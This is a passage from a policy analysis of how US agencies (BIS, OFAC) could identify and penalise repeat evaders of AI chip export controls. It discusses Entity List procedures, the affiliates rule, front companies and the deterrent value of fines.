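A criminal conviction is the safest proof of evasion, but it is the hardest to get because prosecutors usually have to arrest the defendant first. Li Fangwei, the missile-parts trader, stayed in China through two indictments. If only convictions counted, he would not have qualified as a repeat evader even after twelve sanctions.

BIS needs much less to put a foreign company on the Entity List. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS (2008) adopted this standard in August 2008. BIS does not need a court's approval, and an intelligence assessment could presumably be enough evidence. BIS can even list a company that has broken no rule, either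 because its conduct risks a violation or because its government keeps blocking American inspections.

Being listed twice on the Entity List is not the same as committing two violations. BIS also cannot put US persons on the list, so a test that counted listings would not cover American brokers like those charged in Operation Gatekeeper.

Fines are a better basis for counting repeat evaders, although many are imposed through settlements. Under its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, BIS considers a company's earlier penalties, settlements and warning letters. BIS sends a warning letter when it thinks a violation may have occurred but does not want to impose a fine. The letter does not establish that the company broke the law.

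OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017) define a violation as a company's first if the company has received no penalty notice or formal "Finding of Violation" from OFAC in the previous five years. OFAC will then generally cut the base penalty by up to 25 per cent. A settlement doesn't count as a penalty notice or a Finding of Violation, so a company that settled last year can still be treated as a first offender, although OFAC may give it a smaller reduction.

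A repeat-evader rule should probably count settlements, since otherwise a wealthy evader could keep paying for a clean record. Some companies settle only because fighting the case would cost more, so a settlement agreement should state that it will count. A warning letter should count only as notice that BIS objects to the company's conduct, which makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance next time.

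### How many violations, and over what period

One shipment can produce several violations. BIS gives the example of an exporter that misclassifies a product and, as a result, ships it without the necessary licence and makes two false statements in the electronic filing. That one mistake leads to three violations, so a rule that counted charges would class a careless exporter as a repeat evader after a single shipment. OFAC avoids this by treating similar violations as one if it deals with them in a single notice.

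OFAC looks back from the date of the new transaction, so a violation counts as a repeat only if it came after an earlier penalty. If a broker smuggles chips in January and June and receives its first penalty in December, neither shipment is a repeat, but a shipment the following January would be.

The drawback of this approach is that a first offence can run for a long time when enforcement is slow. The alleged Janford and ALX schemes would each count as a first offence, however long they ran. That seems acceptable, because the government can still punish a large first offence according to its size. The heavier penalty for repeat evaders is meant for those that an earlier penalty did not stop.

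BIS sets no time limit on the history it considers, whereas OFAC generally looks back only five years. A limit lets a company that has reformed, as Norinco seems to have done, eventually clear its record. An evader could also wait out the limit, but five years out of the chip trade would mean missing at least two generations of chips.

Neither agency sets the number of violations that makes someone a repeat evader. BIS says only that repeated unauthorised exports could justify a denial order where a single one might bring just a fine. The simplest threshold would be two episodes with a penalty or formal finding between them. Waiting for a third makes sense mainly if the earlier ones might have been honest mistakes, and requiring that the violations be committed knowingly deals with those more directly.

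### Whether the evader has to know

Criminal export cases require a wilful violation but civil cases do not, so BIS can bring civil cases in a much wider variety of circumstances (BIS, 2015). OFAC's civil cases do not depend on intent either (National Law Review).

Without a knowledge requirement, this standard would tend to miss repeat evaders and catch companies that make honest errors. A server manufacturer that fills thousands of foreign orders a year could easily make two such errors in five years. A broker who sets up a company for one smuggling deal and then closes it commits only one violation under that company's name.

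The export rules define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), which partly answers the usual objection that requiring knowledge rewards people for not asking. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for a reseller's actions only if they know that it intends to divert the chips. But they must inquire when a deal shows warning signs, and they may not avoid information in order to stay ignorant.

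Concealment is often the best evidence that someone violated export controls knowingly rather than by mistake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly staged non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

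### The disputed gap of 2025–26

It is harder to say what a company knew when parts of the government disagree about the rule, as happened with sales of advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS first required a licence for these sales in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, it did not say what would happen to the older requirement the rule had moved.

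An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026 argued that the 2023 licence requirement had lapsed in practice, which would have let a server maker sell Nvidia's best chips to Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. The memo spread quickly through the US government. Two days later, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said it was still enforcing the requirement. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also applied to servers containing the chips.

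Critics believed that Chinese companies had already used the gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that they had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). One person in the chip industry estimated the number of chips to be in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* suggested that lawful purchases could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia the year before.

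This evidence is weak because the estimate comes from a single unnamed source and Malaysia's data-centre boom would have raised its imports anyway. Bloomberg's Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

A BIS official told Hawkins that the gap had never existed and that anyone who shipped without a licence had broken the law, but other Trump officials thought such sales had been legal until the Sunday notice. Some companies had read the rules as the BIS official did and applied for licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia called the gap a "social media story" and said its partners had never relied on it. Nvidia itself could not have used the gap, because BIS had sent it a separate letter requiring it to get a licence.

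BIS has the better argument on the text. It had promised not to enforce new requirements, and this one dated from 2023. In *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also treated it as still in force. But BIS weakened its position in November 2026 by writing in the remote-access rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", a line quoted by The Vanguard USA. BIS could reply that it had been enforcing only the 2023 requirement, regardless of where the text appeared, but an exporter in 2025 could hardly have worked that out from the announcement.

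Even the critics disagreed about whether the buyers had done anything wrong. McGuire thought the gap had let subsidiaries buy chips without a licence. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the chips "unlawfully procured" in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) and wanted the Commerce Department to start revoking access to them. The guidance instead allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had, at least for the time being.

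The fairest repeat-evader rule would leave purchases from that year off a company's record unless BIS had individually told the company to get a licence, as it had told Nvidia, or the company had hidden its Chinese parent from the seller. A company that honestly relies on a gap for Chinese subsidiaries has little reason to hide that it is one. Every exporter had public notice from 31 May 2026, so later sales without a licence should count.

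A company would have a particularly strong defence if BIS had told it in writing that it needed no licence. The anonymous memo alleged that BIS had issued such an opinion in spring 2026, but offered no evidence. The BIS official said this was false, and that the agency was still checking its records for other written communications. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS for any such document.

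Warren's main complaint was about another possible gap, in a January 2025 rule for foundries. Under that rule, foundries must presume that the advanced chips they make need an export licence unless they have carried out certain checks. BIS wrote it after Huawei used a front company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Warren argued that the rule depended on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and became ineffective when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement. BIS denied this too. It tightened the foundry controls in November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the argument now matters mainly for chips made before then.

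### Whose record it is

Suppose a family owns 80 per cent of Alder, a chip reseller in Singapore. The rest belongs to an outside investor who knows nothing about its daily business. Alder diverts one shipment to China and BIS fines it. The family closes Alder and opens Birch in Malaysia, with the same investor. Birch diverts one shipment, pays a fine and closes. The family then opens a third company, Cedar, in Singapore, and Cedar does the same. Alder's logistics manager, who had no part in the diversion, has moved to an unrelated distributor.

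| Violations count against | Result | Innocent people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Three companies with one violation each, so no repeat evader | None here. If Alder had stayed open and offended three times, the investor's stake would have suffered and a newly hired manager would have inherited its record |
| Every owner | The family and the investor have three violations each | The investor |
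| Whoever controls the company | The family has three violations | The investor, if BIS mistakes a board seat or a veto for control |
| Every manager | The logistics manager has one violation | The manager, and the distributor if it later makes an error of its own |
| The whole network | Everyone connected with the three companies has three violations | The investor, the manager and possibly the distributor |

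Counting violations by company is the easiest method to apply, but also to evade. Under OFAC's definition, each of the three companies would be a first offender, and the family could receive the first-offence discount three times. Separate national records would not help much, because Singapore's would show two companies with one violation each, and Malaysia's would show one company with one violation.

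BIS's penalty guidelines take a better approach by letting BIS attribute to a company the "prior involvement" of its owners, directors, officers and other related persons in export violations, where effective enforcement requires it. BIS could therefore treat the Cedar case as a third offence. Because the provision requires "involvement", it ought not to count against the investor or the logistics manager, who owned or worked for an offending company without taking part in the offence. OFAC's guidelines contain no such provision.

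The BIS guidelines also protect honest buyers of a business. If a company acquires Birch, takes reasonable steps to find the old violation, corrects it and reports it, BIS typically will not hold that violation against the new owner. The family could not easily exploit this by selling Birch to a cousin, because the cousin would have to report the diversion.

Control is the best basis for the count, but someone has to prove who has it. A simple ownership threshold helps only with careless evaders, because the family could cut its stake to 49 per cent and have a friend hold the other 51. The 50 per cent test that BIS wrote for affiliates of listed companies, and later suspended, has the same weakness. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that BIS also treated significant minority stakes as a warning sign. A better test would also cover who appoints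 the managers, supplies the money and gives the orders. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners before they ship, but rate this method's effectiveness as only medium.

### What a company can contest

The main arguments for a low standard of proof are the need for speed and secrecy. A company that learns that BIS plans to list it can bring its orders forward or move its inventory to a new firm, and an open hearing might expose an informant. But a low standard makes mistakes more likely, and a chip reseller that BIS wrongly lists could go out of business before anyone corrects the mistake.

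The End-User Review Committee usually decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove or change its entry, and BIS replies with a written decision that is final within the agency. To get off the list, the company has to persuade the committee that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. The removal rule does not require BIS to hold a hearing or show the company the evidence against it. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute on court review of agencies, so a company that sues is mainly limited to claiming that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

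A company facing a fine has stronger rights. BIS lets it answer a proposed charging letter, and if the two sides cannot settle, the case can go before an administrative law judge. OFAC sends the company a notice describing the alleged violations and the proposed penalty, and considers its written reply before making a final decision.

A repeat-evader rule could use both procedures. BIS would list Cedar at once, on reasonable cause, to stop the next shipment. It would impose the heavier and longer penalties for repetition only after an administrative law judge had confirmed the earlier violations and the family's control of all three companies. The investor and the logistics manager could argue before the judge, who is outside the committee, that they had neither controlled the companies nor taken part in the diversions. The judge's review would delay the heavier penalties, and BIS might have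 to give them up in cases that rest on intelligence it cannot disclose.

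## Listing companies by name

Adding a company to the Entity List is usually BIS's quickest way to interrupt an evader's purchases, but the people behind that company can often keep buying through another one.

### From proposal to publication

Any agency represented on the End-User Review Committee may propose a company for listing. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the president. A single agency can therefore delay a removal but cannot prevent one the president wants.

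The published entry gives the company's country, name, aliases and addresses, the items that need a licence, and the policy for reviewing applications. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) contains 12 entries, including one for Inspur Electronic Information, a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur Group, with eight aliases and 19 addresses. The addresses include No. 1036 on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road", which are presumably the same street, since Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave". Exporters need a licence to send this company anything subject to US export rules, and BIS reviews applications under a "policy of denial". For the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, listed the same day, BIS applies a slightly milder presumption of denial.

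Those entries took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before their official publication. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS skip the usual public notice and comment. Goods already aboard a carrier that day to fill a real order could continue to their destination without a new licence until midnight on 24 April. This grace period did not cover goods still in a warehouse, even if the buyer had paid for them.

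A company's request for removal goes through the same 30-day vote. According to BIS, the committee also reviews the whole list every year to check whether the reasons for each entry still hold, whether names and addresses are correct, and whether to add or drop any affiliates.

In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese company, along with six aliases attached to a different entry. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*, BIS cited promises of better export compliance and new information about how the aliases related to the named company. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that BIS published the decision the same week it suspended a much larger rule under a trade truce with China. BIS's stated reasons may fully explain the removals, but the timing makes it hard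 to rule out diplomacy as a factor.

### Which goods an entry covers

A basic entry covers every item already "subject to" US export rules, including anything made in the United States or shipped from there, however ordinary. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, said in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*: "if it's a toothbrush or server — license required, license denied."

Foreign-made goods sold to a buyer in China generally fall under US rules only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or if a foreign direct product rule applies. Chinese dealers can therefore lawfully sell some Nvidia products to listed universities if the products are made outside the United States, fall below the performance limits and contain little enough controlled content. Analysts at Georgetown University estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products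 needed no licence for sale in China.

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, shows how much this gap can matter. The United States listed Huawei on 16 May 2019 but softened the listing with a temporary general licence (Winston & Strawn, *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, 2019). American suppliers now needed licences, but TSMC could keep making the chips Huawei designed, because a chip made in Taiwan usually contained too little American content to require one.

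BIS dealt with this in two steps. In May 2020 it extended its rules to foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed and that a factory produced with American equipment. Huawei could still have bought ready-made chips from other designers, so in August BIS extended the rules again, to almost any foreign-made chip produced with American technology or tools if Huawei was a party to the deal. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The 2019 entry had mostly restricted American sellers, but the new rules applied to a Taiwanese factory because of the machines it used. The rules still relied on the factory to recognise its customer, which is why Huawei could later order chips from TSMC through a front company.

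BIS marks Huawei and certain affiliates with Footnote 1. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a similar marking, Footnote 4, for companies connected with supercomputers and advanced chips. BIS first applied it to 28 parties already on the list, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Footnote 4 works through two tests, and a foreign-made item has to meet both:

- The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is. Nearly every modern chip meets this test, because chip factories everywhere use American machines.
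- A Footnote 4 company is the buyer, recipient or user, or the item will go into something that the company makes or orders.

Footnote 4 adds little to the controls on the most powerful AI chips. After BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed without it in November 2026, former State Department official Chris McGuire argued that the entry would barely affect Megaspeed's chip purchases, since TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers such processors worldwide, so the entry's presumption of denial applies to them anyway. Tom's Hardware has the better argument. Footnote 4 would mainly have extended the entry to weaker chips, networking parts and other foreign-made hardware for data centres.

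### Sugon and Nettrix

BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, in June 2019. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) cites Sugon's public statements that its machines had military uses and users. BIS added three affiliates at the same time, including the chip designer Hygon (spelled "Higon" in the rule). It did not accuse the three of specific misconduct but relied on the risk created by Sugon's direct or indirect ownership of them.

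Sugon reorganised within weeks. In July it sold its entire 30 per cent stake in Suma, a server manufacturer, to another company. The buyer's legal representative, Nie Hua, had been Sugon's senior vice president when Sugon went public in 2014. In December Qin Xiaoning, a Sugon vice president who ran one of its main product divisions, led about 200 former Sugon employees in forming a new company, Nettrix. Asia Times (2024) reconstructed these moves from public records.

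Nettrix was not on the list, so it could buy American processors. By the end of 2022 it had more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia, and in 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers built around graphics chips. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a 2024 New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu, described executives who had bypassed American restrictions by creating a new company. Asia Times' account of the investigation identifies the company as Nettrix and adds that all of its top executives came from Sugon, that they still shared a complex with Sugon, and that the two companies sold to several of the same customers.

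Nettrix denied helping Sugon get round the sanctions and said its sales had broken no rules. Sugon told investors that it did business with Nettrix but held no shares in it. Sugon also said it had laid off hundreds of people after its listing, which could innocently explain why some of them joined a competitor. That explanation fits the executives less well, because their business ties outlasted the split. According to Hygon's 2022 prospectus, Qin, Nie and Sugon's president were partners in an investment vehicle that owned 12.86 per cent of Hygon.

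BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after the company's founding, with a Footnote 4 designation and a policy of denial for license applications. BIS cited Nettrix's part in developing China's exascale supercomputers, the fastest class, and the "significant manufacturing capabilities" it had given Sugon. BIS did not have to prove that Nettrix was Sugon under another name. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry calling that round of listings "typical hegemonism".

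For almost three of those five years, no country-wide rule kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Nettrix could buy chips that Sugon could not. After October 2022, Nettrix needed a licence for the best chips, like any other Chinese company, but weaker ones remained available.

The pattern may be repeating. Changkuai, a server company that says it was founded in 2023, appears in Nvidia's public directory of partners. The Wire China found that Changkuai's website uses a registration number belonging to Hygon, and that its ten recent patent applications all name the same three inventors. Those three names also appear on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix. One match would mean little because many Chinese people share the same name, but three matches and the shared registration number are unlikely to be a coincidence. None of the companies responded to The Wire China. Nvidia said that joining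 its partner network does not mean a company receives its products.

### Naming the affiliates

The simplest response to evaders who replace listed companies with new ones is to list more companies. BIS named 68 Huawei affiliates with Huawei in May 2019, then 46 more that August and 38 in August 2020. Naming affiliates makes an exporter's job easy, because every forbidden customer is on a published list. But BIS can name only the companies it knows about, and each one needs its own evidence and vote.

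When BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023, it left out the subsidiaries that bought many of Inspur's chips. At the time, a listing did not cover legally separate subsidiaries. Even so, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, chip companies then tried to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with them, according to TechRepublic. BIS listed six of the subsidiaries two years after it listed Inspur Group.

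The Entity List is for foreign parties, so it could not include Aivres, Inspur's subsidiary in California. According to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, the sign outside the Californian office changed from Inspur to Aivres not long after Inspur was listed in 2023. Trade records show Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and related equipment. Much of this went to companies that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials have begun to look into the business, but no agency has announced a finding against it. Nvidia says it works with its partners to make sure their sales are lawful.

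Some networks take much longer to name. BIS listed Pakistan's Advanced Engineering Research Organization in 2014. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in October 2024 BIS was still adding front companies and purchasing agents that it said had bought American goods for the organisation.

### Listing addresses

Front companies need addresses and often share them. In June 2024 BIS began to list addresses as well as companies, starting with eight in Hong Kong that it linked to shipments to Russia. A company using a listed address can trigger a licence requirement even if BIS doesn't know the company exists.

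By one count, more than 1,400 entities were using sixteen listed addresses, or nearly 90 at each. A single vote to list an address can therefore cover dozens of companies, including some that do not yet exist. But this reach also calls for caution, because hundreds of small companies in Hong Kong may register at the office of one corporate-services firm, and the count does not measure how many of the 1,400 ever diverted anything. An honest importer might learn that its address is listed only when a supplier cancels an order.

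Evaders can also move. Days after Inspur was listed in 2023, its main business registered a new address down the road. A New York Times reporter found little there, and a security guard said the company was still based at its old industrial park. China's National University of Defense Technology, on the list since 2015, bought goods using an alias and four addresses that its entry did not include. BIS added them in 2019.

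Listed addresses are probably most useful against brokers who set up companies in batches, since moving offices takes time and may disrupt deliveries. An address is more useful as a clue when the target is a large manufacturer with a campus. Maginfra, the supposed front company in the H200 licensing records, gave an address in the same office complex as an Inspur subsidiary.

### The 50 per cent rule

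BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. It applies the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. BIS wanted to stop restricted companies from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, and borrowed the ownership test from OFAC. Ownership by parties on BIS's list of military end users, and by some parties under OFAC sanctions, also counts towards the 50 per cent.

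The 50% rule adds together the stakes of listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 per cent of a third company, which the rule would cover. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership because, as BIS (2025) explains, a company covered through its owners counts as a restricted owner itself. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 50 per cent of a chip reseller, the rule covers both the holding company and the reseller, even though the listed company's economic share of the reseller is only 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

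When a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company, even if they come from the smaller owner. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) adds that a foreign direct product rule that applies to an owner also applies to the affiliate. If a party with a lenient entry owns 45 per cent of a company and a Footnote 4 party owns another 5 per cent, the whole company gets Footnote 4 treatment.

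The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it in return for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths, and BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. In November 2026, as the two governments prolonged their truce, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. BIS did not change the rule and, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), put off considering the public comments. The rule is still suspended as of 5 December 2026, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) expects its requirements to return after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

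Six weeks is too short to tell whether the rule works, but the cases above give some idea of what it would cover. The last column is based on the assumption that none of the companies has its own entry.

| Company | Connection to a listed company | Would the 50 per cent rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | Sugon was its majority owner in 2019 | Yes, on the 2019 ownership |
| Inspur Electronic Information | BIS calls it a subsidiary of Inspur Group | Only if listed parties own at least half of it |
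| Aivres | Inspur's subsidiary in California | No, because the rule excludes US companies |
| Nettrix | Former Sugon executives founded and run it | Apparently not, since Sugon says it owns no shares |
| Maginfra | Former Inspur inventors filed many of its patents | Apparently not, since the Jinan city government owns it |

The rule would have covered any Inspur subsidiary at least half owned by its parent, without the two-year wait. It would also cover a new subsidiary from the day it was created, sooner than any committee could list it. But it does not cover Nettrix, the best-documented replacement for a listed AI server maker.

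Maginfra was founded in February 2025 and has no direct link to Inspur on paper. Its reported ownership ties to sanctioned firms would count under the 50 per cent rule only if they added up to at least half. It brought more than $700 million worth of servers into China from Malaysia in one six-month period. The New York Times, citing documents it had seen, reports that the Trump administration approved Maginfra for H200 chips. Listed Chinese companies generally face denial for those chips, while unlisted ones get case-by-case review, so a replacement company can be valuable even if it still has to apply for a licence.

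BIS would do better to use both methods. An automatic ownership rule could deal with ordinary subsidiaries, leaving the committee free to investigate companies connected by their staff, patents and premises. The committee does not need new powers for this, because such evidence can already meet the "reasonable cause" standard, but it may lack political support. Six current and former officials told The New York Times that the Commerce Department no longer wanted to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia, and the newspaper counted ten months without a new listing, the longest gap in 18 years. A White House official responded that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history. BIS has since listed Megaspeed and six affiliates.

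### What listing costs everyone else

When the rules list companies by name, an exporter can check a customer against the government's Consolidated Screening List in seconds. The 50 per cent rule would make that list incomplete, so exporters would have to find out who owns each foreign customer. A large chip maker can pay for a corporate database and a team to use it, but a small distributor may find that the database doesn't show a customer's owners. Nettrix, for example, had never published its shareholders.

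An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring advises clients that this duty continues during the suspension. An exporter that honestly misses an owner can still face a penalty, although its ignorance may reduce the amount, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). Many exporters will presumably refuse any customer whose ownership is unclear. That would stop some front companies, but exporters would also lose sales to private companies that are merely secretive.

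The rule can also catch innocent companies. If two listed investors each held a quarter of a business that neither of them ran, the business would lose access to American goods even though its other shareholders had done nothing wrong. Those shareholders could try to buy out the listed investors, which BIS might count as a success. Matching companies by name can also lead to mistakes, because unrelated companies can have similar names and the list contains errors, such as "Suma Techology" in the March 2025 rule.

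Publication also alerts the target. The committee can avoid this by having BIS send "is informed" letters, which require particular exporters to get a licence without publicly listing the customer. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about Chinese subsidiaries abroad. A letter leaves the evader uncertain for longer, but a supplier that does not receive one may go on selling to the same customer in good faith. Letters therefore suit a market with a few large sellers, such as the market for new AI chips, better than the resale trade.

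Listed companies have had unusually long warning of the 50 per cent rule. They have known the threshold since the autumn of 2025, and the rule's suspension has given them more than a year to sell down their stakes to below it. Sugon needed only about a month to sell its stake in Suma.

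## Fines and trading bans for a second offence

An Entity List entry can block an evader's future orders, but it does not recover the profit from past ones, and BIS cannot use it against Americans. Fines, prosecutions and denial orders can recover that profit and apply to Americans, as long as the evader has money, people or suppliers that US law can reach.

### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act sets the same maximum penalties for first and repeat offences. Under *Penalties*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed amount to $374,474, according to BIS's *Penalties* web page. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the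 government shutdown in autumn 2025 kept statisticians from publishing the price index that agencies need for the yearly increase.

The fixed amount matters only for transactions below about $187,000. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs more than that, so the maximum fine for almost any order of AI servers is twice the order's price.

For a wilful violation, the Act also allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A convicted person forfeits the goods, any property used in the crime and the gross proceeds, meaning the whole sale price, not just the profit.

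A denial order shuts a party out of trade in US-controlled items. BIS can impose one as a civil penalty after giving the party notice and the chance of a hearing. It can also impose one for up to ten years on someone convicted of an export offence or of certain related crimes, such as smuggling or lying to federal officials. To prevent an imminent or continuing violation, BIS can issue a temporary order of up to 180 days without first hearing from the party. It can generally renew the order for another 180 days, or for up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated violations.

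After a conviction, BIS can extend the ban to anyone connected with the convicted person through ownership, control, a position of responsibility or other business ties. It has to prove the connection and offer a hearing. Suppose a court convicted the family behind Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three imaginary resellers, over Alder's shipment alone. BIS could then ban Birch and Cedar without showing that either had shipped anything illegally.

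Because the Act sets no higher maximum for a second offence, BIS often has to write the extra penalty into the settlement of the first. It can suspend part of a fine, or an entire denial order, for a probation period. If the company breaks the terms, BIS can activate the suspended penalty without building a full new case. A settlement can also require the company to pay for an outside monitor, who checks its export records and reports to the government. Both tools depend on the company still existing in a few years.

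### When a fine deters

A broker who sells servers worth V at a profit margin of m earns mV. If the maximum fine is 2V and the broker has a probability p of paying it, the expected fine is 2Vp. The deal stops being worthwhile when 2Vp > mV, or p > m/2. The chance of paying must therefore exceed 7.5 per cent for the expected fine to outweigh a 15 per cent margin, and 25 per cent for a 50 per cent margin.

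These thresholds are harder to reach than they look, because p is the chance that a broker pays the fine, which is lower than the chance of getting caught. If investigators detect three deals in ten, prove half of those cases and collect half of the fines, p is only 7.5 per cent. The formula also assumes the maximum fine, which BIS's penalty guidelines reserve for egregious violations that the company did not report itself. If BIS settled for half the value of the deal, a broker with a 50 per cent margin could be caught every time and still break even.

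The table shows how other penalties change the threshold. The third row assumes that a denial order would cost the company future profits worth three times the deal.

| What the evader loses | Amount | Chance needed at a 15% margin | Chance needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum civil fine | 2V | 7.5% | 25% |
| The fine, plus forfeited gross proceeds | 3V | 5% | 16.7% |
| The fine, plus future profits lost to a ban | 5V | 3% | 10% |
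| Whatever is left in a nearly empty company | 0.1V | Impossible | Impossible |

A trading ban is the most powerful of these sanctions against a manufacturer, whose future sales are worth far more than any one illegal deal. But it adds nothing against a company set up for a single purpose.

The last row is the shell company. If it sells $10 million worth of servers at a 50 per cent margin, passes the $5 million profit to its owners and keeps $200,000 in the bank, BIS can fine it $20 million but collect at most $200,000. The scheme is therefore profitable even if detection is certain. Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in Florida, never did any real-estate business, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Such a company probably has few assets beyond its bank balance for the government to seize, so the penalty has to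 fall on the people behind it.

Prison is hard to express as a multiple of V. A dealer who would accept a 20 per cent chance of a fine might refuse a 2 per cent chance of ten years in prison. But the threat of prison deters only people within reach of American or allied police, and Li Fangwei was beyond their reach.

Repeat evasion should in theory be riskier, because a broker who does ten deals, each with a 5 per cent chance of detection, has a 40 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. If investigators then trace all ten through bank records and the broker is fined for every one, the fine deters even at a 50 per cent margin. If they prove only the latest deal, the chance of being fined for each deal is still 5 per cent, and evasion is profitable at either margin. Brokers who open a new company for each deal do so partly to keep investigators from connecting the deals.

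Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows their real profit margins. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in three cases reported in the press, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. The comparison suggests how outmatched the agency was, but it is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the profits are estimates from news stories and the budget pays for policing all dual-use exports, not only chips. The same report points out that several cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. The legal maximum was already high enough to wipe out those profits if the government had caught the smugglers and they had been able to pay.

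The budget has grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) put enforcement funding at $122 million for fiscal year 2026 and asked Congress for $301 million for 2027. The request would increase enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669 and officers overseas from 25 to 65.

BIS also wants higher maximum fines. Peters (2026), who runs enforcement under Kessler, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the current maximums "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared them with those for arms exports, where the fine can reach about $1.2 million per violation. The difference matters mostly for small shipments, because BIS can already impose fines of up to twice a deal's value, which exceeds $1.2 million for any deal above $600,000.

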